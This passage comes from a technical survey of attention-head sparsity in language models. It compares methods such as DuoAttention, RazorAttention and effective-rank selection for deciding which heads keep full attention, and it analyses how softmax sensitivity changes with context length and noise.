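At 50%, the LongBench average shows no loss, but scores on individual tasks changed in both directions. The score on a Chinese classification task fell from 38.0 to 30.0, and the score on a code-completion task rose from 38.9 to 46.1. At 25%, the average fell by three points. Dialogue summarization lost about nine points, and English single-document question answering lost about eight. "Near-lossless" therefore fairly describes the needle tests and the 50% setting, but not LongBench at 25%.

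DuoAttention and StreamingLLM use the same total memory and differ only in how they distribute it, so the gap between their scores is good evidence that heads differ in what they need. The gap can be large even for short prompts. On MBPP, a set of small programming problems, Llama-3-70B scored 47.9 with full attention and, at half the memory, 47.1 with DuoAttention and 5.6 with StreamingLLM. On MMLU, the three scores were within two points of each other. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that retrieval heads matter more for using the prompt, even a short one, than for recalling facts from training.

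### Choosing heads from their attention patterns

Two other methods sort heads by where they attend, without measuring how restricting a head's view affects the output. According to Xiao and colleagues, FastGen profiles each head on the user's prompt and discards tokens based on that profile. The user sets the share of attention weight to preserve, so the memory saved varies between prompts.

*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) profiles heads once, on 2,500 random tokens repeated four times. It measures how much weight each head puts on an earlier copy of the current token (the echo score) and on the token after that copy (the induction score). The 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores keep all their keys and values. Every other head keeps only those for the first 4 tokens and the most recent 4,000, or the most recent fifth of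 the text if that is longer. In grouped-query models, if one head in a group qualifies, the whole group keeps all its keys and values.

The heads that lose distant tokens also get a "compensation token", whose key $\hat k$ and value $\hat v$ are plain averages over the $N_d$ dropped tokens. In the softmax it counts $N_d$ times:

$$o=\frac{N_d\,e^{q\cdot\hat k}\,\hat v+\sum_{j\in\text{kept}}e^{q\cdot k_j}v_j}{N_d\,e^{q\cdot\hat k}+\sum_{j\in\text{kept}}e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

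In the identity, the compensation token replaces the missing $\bar v_{\text{drop}}$. The replacement is exact for head D, which gives every token the same score, even if the kept and dropped averages differ. It fails for head C because the needle is now one of 932 tokens in a plain average, so its share of the output falls from 90% to about 0.1%. Concentration therefore matters once a method summarises what it drops, because an average can replace diffuse attention to distant text but not attention to a single distant token.

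Tang and colleagues found that the compensation token improved needle scores considerably. They also varied how many induction heads kept full attention in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, always adding the 1% of echo heads:

| Induction heads kept | Needle score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69.5 |
| 8% | 78.4 |
| 11% | 84.6 |
| 14% | 86.6 |
| All heads keep full attention | 87.1 |

The score rises steadily with no sharp break, so no natural number of retrieval heads is apparent. Tang and colleagues chose 14% as a compromise between memory and accuracy.

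Xiao and colleagues compared their gates with attention profiling in Mistral-7B, using a passkey of eight words hidden at 100 different depths in a text of 30,000 words. The gates selected much better heads. Both methods used the passkey data, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing heads. It doesn't test the full RazorAttention method, which uses random tokens, a long window and a compensation token.

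DuoAttention also beat FastGen across 16 LongBench tasks with Llama-3-8B, 40.0 to 32.8, at a similar memory budget. Xiao and colleagues had no official FastGen code and used a community version, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. FastGen did better on English passage retrieval, 93.1 to 87.0.

### What later systems kept and changed

*LServe* uses DuoAttention's gates to give half the heads the streaming mask. During generation, each remaining head reads only the blocks of stored tokens that best match the current query. *LServe* reports that about 4,096 tokens are enough at any context length, whereas in RTPurbo a fixed budget of the same size halved the score on a needle test with several keys. Both results can be right, since they come from different models and tests, and a head can lose much of its attention weight without much change in its output.

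*ZIGZAGATTENTION* (Liu, Zhang and Song, 2025) makes every layer all retrieval heads or all streaming heads, because the software has to compute attention twice when a layer contains both. Restricting a retrieval head adds its gate value to a penalty, and giving a streaming head full attention subtracts a tenth of its gate value. The method picks the combination of layers with the lowest total penalty.

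Generation became up to 37% faster. With half the layers streaming, Llama-3-8B averaged 38.4 on LongBench, compared with 39.5 for DuoAttention and 39.8 for full attention. The drop was larger in question answering, where the mean over the six English tasks was 29.9 with whole layers streaming, 33.4 with DuoAttention and 33.9 with full attention. Streaming whole layers raised both code-completion scores by about seven points over full attention. Assigning roles to whole layers seems to remove some heads that question answering needs.

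*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes both the test and the replacement. It uses activation patching on needle tests in Qwen3-1.7B, replacing each head's output with its output on a text that differs only in the hidden answer. A head's importance is how much this reduces the correct answer's lead over the false one, divided by the reduction from swapping the whole text. The paper then traces which earlier heads feed the important ones and counts those too.

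Heads not selected for full attention get linear attention instead of a streaming mask. Linear attention compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size summary, and the model then needs retraining. With full attention for 25% of the heads, selecting them by importance gave a score of 98.7 on single-needle tests of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Selecting the same number at random within each layer gave 87.1, and selecting at random across the whole model gave 59.4.

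Importance scores alone aren't enough to decide which heads should keep full attention, though. When only one head in eight kept it, requiring at least one such head in every layer raised the model's test score from 81.4 to 88.7, and from 58.1 to 81.0 on longer texts. Some heads with lower importance scores were evidently more useful than the higher-scoring heads they replaced.

### Why estimates range from 5% to 50%

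| Method | Criterion | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Copying score above 0.1 | 3–6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Importance of at least 0.01 | 6.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | Highest echo and induction scores | 15% |
| Xiao and colleagues, separate keys | Highest quarter of gates | 25% |
| Xiao and colleagues, grouped keys | Highest half of gates | 50% |

These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Wu and colleagues count heads whose most attended token is the one the model is copying. DuoAttention counts any head that depends on distant tokens, including one that gathers diffuse information or helps a later head find its target. It also measures error across the entire final hidden state, so a head can get a high gate if restricting its view changes that state, even if the model would still give the right answer.

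Grouping raises the figure further, because a group must keep everything if any of its query heads needs distant text. If 5% of query heads need it and are scattered at random, a group of four has a $1-0.95^4$, or 19%, chance of containing at least one. If 15% need it, the chance is 48%. Real heads may cluster within groups, which would lower these percentages, and grouping can't explain the 25% in Llama-2-7B, where no head shares its keys.

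The length of the window matters too, since DuoAttention's streaming heads see only a few hundred recent tokens and RazorAttention's see at least 4,000.

Finally, people choose the thresholds. The 25% and 50% figures are memory budgets at which performance held up reasonably well. *LServe* sets its threshold at the median, so half the heads in any model count as retrieval heads.

Tan and colleagues find that only 29 of 448 heads (6.5%) are critical for retrieval and that 407 are replaceable. Yet performance deteriorates noticeably when about 10% of heads keep full attention, which should be more than enough to include all the critical ones. The researchers suggest that the importance scores may be incomplete, or that their architecture and training can't preserve the model's abilities with so few full-attention heads. The scores could be incomplete because they measure heads one at a time.

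### When one head covers for another

Single-head tests understate a head's importance because backup heads can take over when it is missing, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers their scores. To limit the problem, they hold the outputs of all later attention heads at their original values while testing a head, so that later heads can't compensate. They also combine scores from five needle tests, but they still trust the selected set of heads more than the rank of any one head in it.

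To check the selected heads, they removed heads in order of importance and had the model generate answers. Needle accuracy collapsed from near-perfect after they removed the top few heads, about 1% of the total. Removing the same number of random heads left it almost intact. Wu and colleagues' masking experiments showed the same contrast in larger models. Such group ablations establish that the selected heads matter together, whatever their individual scores, but not that the other heads are dispensable, because one of them could be a backup.

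That requires the opposite experiment, in which every head outside the set is restricted at once. Tang and colleagues did this with Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on English questions about single documents, leaving the restricted heads only the latest 4,000 tokens:

| Heads with full attention | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 46.9 |
| Retrieval heads | 45.5 |
| The same number of random heads | 40.7 |
| None | 40.8 |

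Keeping the retrieval heads preserved most of the score, while keeping random heads didn't help. DuoAttention's results are similar in form, with 50% to 75% of heads restricted at once. If a model still performs well with these heads restricted, they can't have been vital backups for one another. They might still back up the heads that kept full attention, but that would matter only if someone restricted those too.

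A head's label may therefore depend on which other heads are restricted. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, call this entanglement, and argue that it undermines any fixed ranking from local to global heads. Their method tries out combinations of heads, limits them to a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, and keeps the combinations that do best on needle tests. They compared it with six fixed rankings in four Qwen3 models. RazorAttention's ranking was one of the two strongest. The other, called Fisher, came from a method for pruning heads. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

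| Heads restricted | Needle: BOSCH | Needle: RazorAttention ranking | Needle: Fisher ranking | LongBench: BOSCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 57.1 |
| 25% | 98.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 52.2 |
| 50% | 90.3 | 82.4 | 89.3 | 41.8 |
| 75% | 72.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 31.6 |

The search beat every fixed ranking at every ratio and model size, though at 50% it led the Fisher ranking by only a point. As more heads were restricted, LongBench scores fell much earlier than needle scores. With half the heads restricted, the model kept 91% of its needle score but only 73% of its LongBench score, so heads that seem safe to restrict on a needle test can matter for other tasks. DuoAttention lost nothing on average at the same ratio, but it used a different model, and its mask also keeps the first tokens.

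Ghaddar and colleagues then checked whether the heads restricted at one ratio were still restricted at the next. Of the heads chosen at a ratio of 50%, 15% to 16% were no longer chosen at 75%. This figure would be 0% with a fixed ranking and 25% if the two selections were unrelated, so the sets are related but far from nested.

Some of this turnover may come from the search, which can't test every combination and may choose inconsistently among heads that matter little. The better scores are stronger evidence than the turnover that interactions between heads matter. How much they matter for DuoAttention is unclear, because Ghaddar and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison. Its gates are trained together, so each one reflects the partial restriction of the others. But the final threshold turns every gate into a yes or no, and that exact combination never occurs while the gates are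 being trained.

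## Predicting a head's role from its weights or from nearby tokens

Retrieval scores, gates and activation patching all require running the model on text, and the choice of text affects which heads they select. A head's weights are the same for every input, so if some form of sparsity in the weights predicted a head's role, one could label every head without running the model.

A head's weights contain information about what it does. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) estimated how strongly each head carries out a given operation without running the model. Across 20 operations and six language models, their estimates correlated with the heads' actual outputs. The Autonomy-of-Heads method (Yang et al., 2026) makes a coarser distinction, using weights to predict whether a head needs distant text.

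### The effective rank of a query-key matrix

Multiplying a head's query and key matrices together gives a single matrix $M$. For the current token's vector $x_t$ and another token's vector $x_j$, this matrix determines the score before scaling:

$$q_t\cdot k_j=x_j^{\top}M\,x_t,\qquad M=W_K^{\top}W_Q$$

Singular value decomposition breaks $M$ into pairs of directions, one for the current token and one for the token it might attend to. If the current token's vector points along the first, the head gives high scores to tokens whose vectors point along the second. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pair $k$. In Qwen3-8B, $M$ has 4,096 rows and columns, but a head of width 128 has at most 128 nonzero singular values. One can compute them from a 128 by 128 matrix, so the method needs little computation.

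The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after dividing them by their sum:

$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_i\sigma_i},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

This is the formula for the effective number of tokens, with singular values in place of attention weights. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.64 and an effective rank of 1.9. Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3.

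Yang and colleagues label heads with a low effective rank as retrieval heads and those with a high effective rank as streaming heads. They reason that a head searching the whole text for particular content relies on a few strong matching directions. In models with grouped-query attention, they average the effective rank over the query heads in each group and sort the groups within each layer by that average. At a streaming ratio of 50%, the half of each layer's groups with the lowest averages keeps full attention, and the other half gets the streaming mask.

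### How well effective rank selects heads

In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a lower effective rank tended to attend farther back. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency within the layers of Qwen3-8B, where these heads also put more weight on tokens over 8,000 positions away. This evidence concerns only where the heads attend.

A passkey test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using texts of 32,000 tokens, measured accuracy on 100 samples as more and more groups of heads received the streaming mask. Accuracy collapsed quickly when the masking started with the groups of lowest effective rank, and hardly changed when it started with the highest. A random order gave results in between.

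The next table shows average LongBench scores when half of the heads keep full attention.

| Heads with full attention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48.65 | 39.10 | 37.94 |
| Lowest effective rank | 47.55 | 38.78 | 34.95 |
| Chosen by DuoAttention | 45.81 | 36.68 | 27.54 |
| Random | 30.89 | 29.53 | 25.57 |
| Highest effective rank | 23.31 | 21.45 | 23.52 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the half of the heads with the lowest effective rank scores 24 points higher than keeping the half with the highest, using the same memory. Reversing the order does worse than choosing heads at random in all three models. Effective rank therefore helps predict which heads need distant text, without requiring any input.

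The method lowers scores more in Qwen2.5-7B, especially on the synthetic retrieval tasks, where the score fell from 28.51 to 19.11. Each layer of this model has only four groups of seven query heads, so choosing two groups allows only six possible selections per layer. Averaging over each group may also hide a retrieval head among six others.

The lead over DuoAttention is less certain than the lead over random selection. In their own DuoAttention experiments, Xiao and colleagues found no average loss on LongBench after restricting half the heads of Llama-3-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, DuoAttention scores only two points above random selection, so its gates may have fit that model poorly.

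Some tests can't show whether the labels are right. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy on MMLU stayed between 0.595 and 0.605 at every proportion of streaming heads tested, including 100%. On Qasper, which asks questions about scientific papers, the score fell from 43.9 with a quarter of the heads streaming to 43.3 with half, 39.2 with three quarters and 13.5 with all. As with RazorAttention's needle scores, there is no obvious cutoff between retrieval and streaming heads.

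### Other measures of the same matrix

If a few dominant directions make a retrieval head, other measures of dominance should work too. One is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 66/64, or 1.03, for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 3 for three equal values. The first matrix is also the more concentrated of the two by effective rank. Yang and colleagues used stable rank to select heads in Llama-3.1-8B, along with two measures of size, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared singular values) and the spectral norm (the largest singular value).

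| Measure used to select heads | LongBench average | Single-document questions | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 47.55 | 46.54 | 64.95 |
| Frobenius norm | 40.05 | 33.55 | 64.20 |
| Spectral norm | 39.59 | 36.46 | 42.99 |
| Stable rank | 32.46 | 23.02 | 22.22 |
| Random | 30.89 | 19.71 | 31.83 |

Selecting heads by stable rank works barely better on average than selecting them at random, and worse on the synthetic tasks. This seriously weakens the claim that concentrated weights indicate a retrieval head, because stable rank measures the dominance of the strongest direction more directly than effective rank does.

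The two measures can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose head P has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, while head Q has ten equal singular values. P has a stable rank of 2 and an effective rank of 89, while Q has a value of 10 on both. P is therefore more concentrated than Q by stable rank but less concentrated by effective rank. The measures disagree because stable rank squares the singular values. P's hundred weak directions make up half of the sum of squares, but 91% of the unsquared sum that effective rank uses.

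The useful signal may therefore lie in the weak directions. Perhaps retrieval heads have fewer of them, whether or not a single direction dominates, but Yang and colleagues don't test this. On the synthetic tasks, the Frobenius norm predicts a head's role nearly as well as effective rank does. Effective rank doesn't depend on the overall scale of the singular values, so the strength of a head's matching seems to carry separate information about its role.

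The method ranks heads only within a layer, so it has no general threshold for a retrieval head. Two heads with the same effective rank could get different labels if one is in layer 5 and the other in layer 25. Every layer also keeps the same share of full-attention heads, which may help on its own, because Tan and colleagues' scores rose when they required at least one such head in every layer. But all four measures in the table use this layout, so it can't explain why effective rank beats the other three.

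The matrix $M$ also leaves out position. Most current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. Yang and colleagues inserted these rotations for distances of up to 128,000 tokens and recomputed the effective ranks. The new order of heads within each layer had an average correlation of at least 0.98 with the old order, and the LongBench average for Llama-3.1-8B changed from 47.55 to 47.58. Leaving out position therefore doesn't harm the selection. But if a head's effective rank hardly depends on distance, that rank can't directly explain why the head prefers nearby or distant tokens.

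Another result makes it unlikely that retrieval needs only a few matching directions. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* compares models that divide the same number of attention parameters into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. In models with 0.6 billion parameters, about 7% of the full-attention heads of width 128 were retrieval heads by Wu and colleagues' score, compared with about 26% of those of width 512. The number of retrieval heads was similar, but each was four times as wide. The average RULER score was 31.3 at width 128 and 41.2 at width 512.

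Widening the queries and keys mattered more than widening the values. A model with queries and keys of width 512 and values of width 128 scored 37.8, while one with the two widths swapped scored 31.3. Scores varied considerably between training runs, but the pattern suggests that retrieval benefits when queries and keys can match along more directions. This is compatible with the results for effective rank, which compare heads of equal width within one layer, because a wide retrieval head could still have a lower effective rank than its neighbours.

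### Concentrated weights and diffuse attention

Effective rank and the effective number of tokens use the same formula, but they don't have to rise and fall together. Multiplying every entry of $M$ by ten leaves the effective rank unchanged but makes the gaps between scores ten times as large, so the attention becomes far more concentrated.

Yang and colleagues report the opposite relation in Qwen3-8B. Excluding sink tokens, effective rank correlated negatively with attention entropy, so heads with more concentrated spectra tended to have more diffuse attention. This makes sense if many of the heads with diffuse spectra are previous-token or other local heads, which can put nearly all their attention on one or two tokens. A head that attends to the whole text also has more tokens to spread its attention over.

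A theoretical result points in the same direction, although its title seems to suggest the opposite. Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, found that attention falls on a few tokens when the eigenvalues of $M$ have a nonzero mean and a small variance. They call a spectrum concentrated when its eigenvalues cluster around one value. If a matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, these are also its singular values, so a spectrum of (1, 1, 1) is concentrated by their definition but diffuse by Yang and colleagues' definition, and the reverse is true of (8, 1, 1).

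Their model also suggests why heads with diffuse spectra might attend to recent tokens. It treats text as a random walk, in which each token's vector equals the previous one plus random noise. Recent tokens then resemble the current one. If the noise is equal in all directions, the expected score of token $i$ out of $T$, relative to the average, is proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{i}{T}-\frac12\Big)\sum_k w_k,$$

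where $w_k$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. When their sum is positive, scores rise towards the end of the text. The strength of this trend relative to random variation depends on $\sum_k w_k/\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$, which is 1.73 for (1, 1, 1) and 1.23 for (8, 1, 1). Equal eigenvalues therefore favour recent tokens more strongly.

This mechanism is possible but not established. The derivation assumes a symmetric matrix and replaces softmax with a piecewise linear function, and real text isn't a random walk. Effective rank also ignores the signs of eigenvalues, so a head with a high effective rank could have positive and negative eigenvalues that cancel.

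Effective rank is not yet an established substitute for the other labels, because Yang and colleagues don't compare it head by head with Wu and colleagues' retrieval scores or with DuoAttention's gates. The LongBench results don't show whether the methods choose the same heads. If only 15% of heads are essential, two methods that each keep half the heads could both include the essential ones and disagree about most of the rest.

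### Heads that switch with the query

A label based on weights is fixed, but a head's need for distant text may change from one token to the next. Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*. They counted a head as local for a given query if at least 60% of its attention weight fell within a local window of the first 16 and latest 112 tokens, and as long-context otherwise.

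In Llama-3-8B, some heads were local for more than 95% of queries and others for less than half. A third group switched between local and non-local. To test whether the switching matters, Donhauser and colleagues restricted heads to the window in two ways. With fixed labels, they always restricted the heads that were most often local. With labels chosen for each query, they restricted the heads that were local for that query.

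Fixed labels allowed up to 60% of heads to be restricted without harming performance, and labels for each query allowed up to 90%. For Llama-3-8B at equal performance, labels for each query allowed about 20 percentage points more heads to be restricted on RULER (roughly 90% against 70%), but only 5 to 10 more on LongBench. The comparison favored fixed labels, because they were chosen using the test prompts.

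The task also affects how many heads need distant text. When Donhauser and colleagues kept a long document in the prompt but replaced the question about it with a request to describe language models in a few sentences, almost every head outside the first layer became local. Across the long-text tasks, though, rankings of heads by how often they were local were highly correlated, so a head's overall tendency is fairly stable even though its behaviour varies from token to token.

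Restricting the heads that are local at each step sometimes improved the answers. With 85% of heads restricted, Qwen2-7B scored over 15 points higher on RULER at 16,000 tokens than with full attention. Its full-attention score was low, and Donhauser and colleagues suggest the model was attending to irrelevant parts of the text.

### Estimating distant attention without computing it

The labels in this experiment require every attention score, so they save no computation. Donhauser and colleagues therefore tried to predict the labels from the scores inside the window. Let $A_{\text{local}}$ be the sum of $e^{s_i}$ over the scores $s_i$ inside the window and $A_{\text{far}}$ the same sum over the $N$ tokens outside. The share of attention weight inside the window is $A_{\text{local}}/(A_{\text{local}}+A_{\text{far}})$, and only $A_{\text{far}}$ takes a lot of computation.

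Their method estimates it in three steps:

1. Describe the distant keys by their mean $\mu_K$ and covariance $\Sigma_K$, as if they came from a Gaussian distribution.
2. For the current query $q$, the distant scores then also follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu_s=q\cdot\mu_K/\sqrt{d_h}$ and variance $\sigma_s^2=q^{\top}\Sigma_Kq/d_h$.
3. The average of $e^s$ over a Gaussian is $e^{\mu_s+\sigma_s^2/2}$, so

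$$A_{\text{far}}\approx N\,e^{\mu_s+\sigma_s^2/2}.$$

The computation needed for this estimate doesn't grow with the length of the text. The variance term matters because a few scores far above the mean add much more to a sum of exponentials than scores equally far below it take away.

The rows below describe a hypothetical head with 10,000 distant tokens and $A_{\text{local}}=60{,}000$. In the first two, the distant scores are exactly Gaussian with mean 0. In the third, one distant token has a score of 12.

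| Distant scores | True $A_{\text{far}}$ | Estimated $A_{\text{far}}$ | True share inside | Estimated share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | 16,500 | 16,500 | 78% | 78% |
| Variance 4 | 73,900 | 73,900 | 45% | 45% |
| Variance 1, plus one score of 12 | 179,200 | 16,600 | 25% | 78% |

When a query spreads the distant scores more widely, the head changes from local to long-context, and the estimate reflects this. In the third row, one distant token, the needle, receives about two thirds of the head's attention weight. The needle hardly changes the mean or variance of 10,000 scores, so the method wrongly labels the head as local. RazorAttention's compensation token fails to capture a single distant token for the same reason.

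The problem also affects methods that summarise smaller groups of keys. *SANTA++* (2026) gives a constructed example of 16 scores with one very high value, in which the true sum of exponentials is about 760 times the estimate from the average key. *COBS* (2026) adds the variance term, applying the formula above to each block of distant keys separately. Outliers are easier to detect in small blocks. The score of 12 would raise the estimate about 3.6-fold in a block of 64 tokens, but by less than 1% among 10,000 tokens.

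On real text, in 8,000-token RULER tasks with Llama-3-8B, the prediction was correct for the half of the heads that were most consistently local, and its accuracy was also high for the others. Among heads that switch between local and long-context behavior, it misclassified long-context heads as local more often than the reverse, which would be expected if it misses outliers.

The estimate of $A_{\text{far}}$ is typically wrong by a factor of 2 to 5. This is usually accurate enough, because $A_{\text{far}}$ and $A_{\text{local}}$ typically differ by a factor of 15 to 50. But for the tenth of heads that most often need distant text, they typically differ by a factor of only about 4 or 5, so errors are more likely for these heads, which matter most.

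Despite these errors, the method did better than fixed labels on RULER at 8,000 tokens in all three models tested. At 16,000 tokens it did worse than fixed labels in Qwen2-7B, and on LongBench it did about as well or slightly better. The largest gain came on a programming task with a few useful examples hidden in about 11,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. On that task, more than 95% of heads could be local at a given step with little loss, whereas performance with fixed labels fell once more than 80% of heads were local.

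The mean and covariance don't have to come from the text in question. Keys from a prompt of random words gave more reliable results than keys from the actual prompt, which failed on a task with very repetitive text. Performance dropped sharply when the random prompt was longer than the actual one. Donhauser and colleagues can't fully explain this. These results suggest that the method mostly detects whether nearby tokens match the query unusually well compared with a generic background, with no information about whether the distant text contains anything relevant.

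### What remains of fixed labels

Several other studies find that heads behave differently at different tokens. In *SparseLoRA*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2025) considered dropping heads that spread their attention evenly, which earlier work had found harmless when a model generates one token at a time. They observed that a head with even attention at one token could be critical at another, so they removed smaller parts of the weight matrices instead. Their illustration covers only three heads and nine tokens, but it shows why a head's attention entropy at the last token is a poor basis for a permanent label.

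*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) divides attention into twelve operations by where the attended token lies, such as the previous token or the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Excluding sinks, the median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention weight, so most heads mix several operations. A mixed head can still fit the label "streaming head", because it may combine several operations without ever needing distant text. For example, attention to tokens 9 to 16 positions back and attention to tokens 17 to 64 positions back count as separate operations.

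The strongest challenge to fixed lists of retrieval heads comes from Lin and colleagues, who applied Wu and colleagues' copying test separately at each generated token, using a random string of characters as the needle. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. They measured the overlap between two sets of heads as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was only 0.28 between consecutive steps, and 0.35 between the active heads and the 20 heads with the highest average scores.

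These figures exaggerate how much the heads change. A set of 13 heads and a set of 20 can't overlap by more than 0.65 on this measure, and a value of 0.35 means that roughly 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads were in the top 20. For the top 100 heads, the overlap would be only 0.13 even if all 13 active heads were among them. Lin and colleagues report an overlap of 0.12, so a fixed list of 100 heads, about a tenth of the total, contains nearly all the heads that copy at a typical step. This contradicts their conclusion that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads.

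Masking the heads active at each step reduced needle accuracy much more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the experimenters first let the model choose a token and then masked the heads whose attention peaked on it. As they masked more of the active heads, other heads from the top 20 began to copy, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 by the time they had masked 20.

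A small neural network identified which heads were active from the model's final hidden state, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.80 and 0.86 across five models. The model computes that state after the heads have run, so this result alone doesn't show that one can choose the heads in advance. However, final hidden states also correlated strongly with the pattern of active heads at the next step.

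Choosing heads at each step, rather than using a fixed set, had a modest practical benefit. Lin and colleagues used the attention of five heads to pick passages for answering questions that require combining several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads chosen at each step gave an F1 score of 0.56, against 0.51 for a fixed set. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed set scored higher, at 0.54 against 0.50. In the other three models, the scores differed by at most 0.02.

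Whether a fixed label is good enough also depends on its purpose. Saving memory requires deciding which heads will never need their distant keys, because a deleted key is unavailable if the head later needs it. A list that includes heads that retrieve only occasionally is more useful for this than knowing which heads are active now. Labeling heads for each query can reduce computation further, but the distant keys and values have to stay in memory.

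## How noise in the scores changes sparse and diffuse attention

A head's scores are rarely exact. Software rounds the stored keys to save memory, a longer text adds tokens that compete with the right one, and rewording a sentence changes the vectors used to compute the scores. We can partly work out from the softmax formula whether sparse attention withstands these disturbances better than diffuse attention, before running any experiment on whole heads.

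### A small change in one score

Let $p_i$ be the attention weight of token $i$ and $s_i$ its score after scaling. Differentiating softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i}=p_i(1-p_i),\qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_i}=-p_i\,p_j.$$

A small change in a token's score changes its attention weight $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that amount, and the other tokens' weights shift in the opposite direction, in proportion to their size, so that the total stays the same.

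| Weight $p$ | Sensitivity $p(1-p)$ | Weight after the score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.269 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

A head is most sensitive to noise in its scores when it splits its attention evenly between two tokens. Its effective number of tokens is then only 2, so it counts as sparse by any measure of concentration. As attention becomes more concentrated, sensitivity therefore rises and then falls. It is low when attention is very diffuse, highest when two tokens share it equally, and low again when one token receives nearly all of it.

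The same holds for the head's output. Suppose every score has its own independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $o$ be the weighted average of the values $v_j$. For small errors, the standard deviation of the output is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2\,(v_j-o)^2}.$$

If every value is 0 or 1, small independent errors in the scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ give the output a standard deviation of about $0.014\sigma$ for a head with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 on two tokens with different values, and $0.35\sigma$ if the weights are equal. For a head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, half with each value, the figure is $0.016\sigma$. The very sparse and very diffuse heads are therefore about equally stable. The sparse head is stable because the leading token keeps nearly all the weight, and the diffuse head is stable because its thousand errors largely cancel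 out.

Errors in the scores cancel only if they are independent. If the scores of all tokens with value 1 rise together by a small amount $\delta$, the diffuse head's output changes by $0.25\delta$, as much as it would if the head split its attention evenly between two tokens.

### How a longer text weakens the target

Suppose a target token leads each of $n$ distractors by a margin $m$ in score. Its attention weight is

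$$p=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-m}}.$$

With a margin of 10, the weight falls as the text grows:

| Distractors | Weight on the target | Weight if its score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The target's score is the same in every row. As the context grows, length alone reduces the target's attention weight from clear dominance, through the sensitive range around 0.5, until most of the weight falls on irrelevant tokens. Variation in the distractors' scores lowers the target's weight further. By the earlier formula for Gaussian scores, a variance of 4 reduces the effective margin from 10 to 8, which gives the target a weight of 0.75 at 1,000 distractors.

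If the number of distractors grows a hundredfold, the target's margin over their scores must grow by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, for it to keep the same attention weight. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention over the whole text can't stay sharp in sufficiently long contexts, because a finite vocabulary limits how large the margin between scores can be.

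This can directly impair retrieval heads, which have to pick one token out of the whole text. A head under the streaming mask avoids the problem because the number of tokens it can attend to stops growing once the window is full. A local head without the mask avoids it only as long as distant tokens keep very low scores.

Long contexts can also disrupt resting heads. In the earlier example of an attention sink, the first token's score was 10 higher than those of 999 others, and it took 0.957 of the weight. With 100,000 others it would take only 0.18, and the head would write a mixture of the other tokens' values at 82% of full strength. That mixture may be small if the values largely cancel. If it isn't, the streaming mask would make the head behave more consistently in long texts than full attention does. This might be one reason Qwen2-7B scored higher on RULER when Donhauser and colleagues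 restricted most of its heads.

### When a dominant signal protects a retrieval head

Wang and colleagues, who proposed in *AdaRoPE* that each head should have its own position settings, prove that a head's output changes little when added text raises its effective number of tokens only slightly. Let $\Delta$ be the relative rise in this number, computed from squared attention weights. If $\Delta$ is positive and small enough, the output changes by at most $\Delta$ times a constant that depends on the text lengths before and after the addition. The theorem assumes that the query stays the same and that the values have bounded size.

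When the target has a margin of 10, increasing the distractors from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the effective number from 1.09 to 1.19 and lowers the target's weight only from 0.96 to 0.92. At 100,000 distractors, the effective number is 31, and the margin no longer keeps attention concentrated on the target.

The requirement that $\Delta$ be positive matters because sparse attention protects a head from many weak competitors but not from a single strong one. Suppose a head puts nearly all its weight on a needle, and the added text contains a decoy with a much higher score. The head switches to the decoy. Its effective number stays close to 1, but its output changes completely. Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring that attention over the original text be at least as concentrated as attention over the added text would be on its own, so the original text needs a dominant signal and the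 added text must not contain one.

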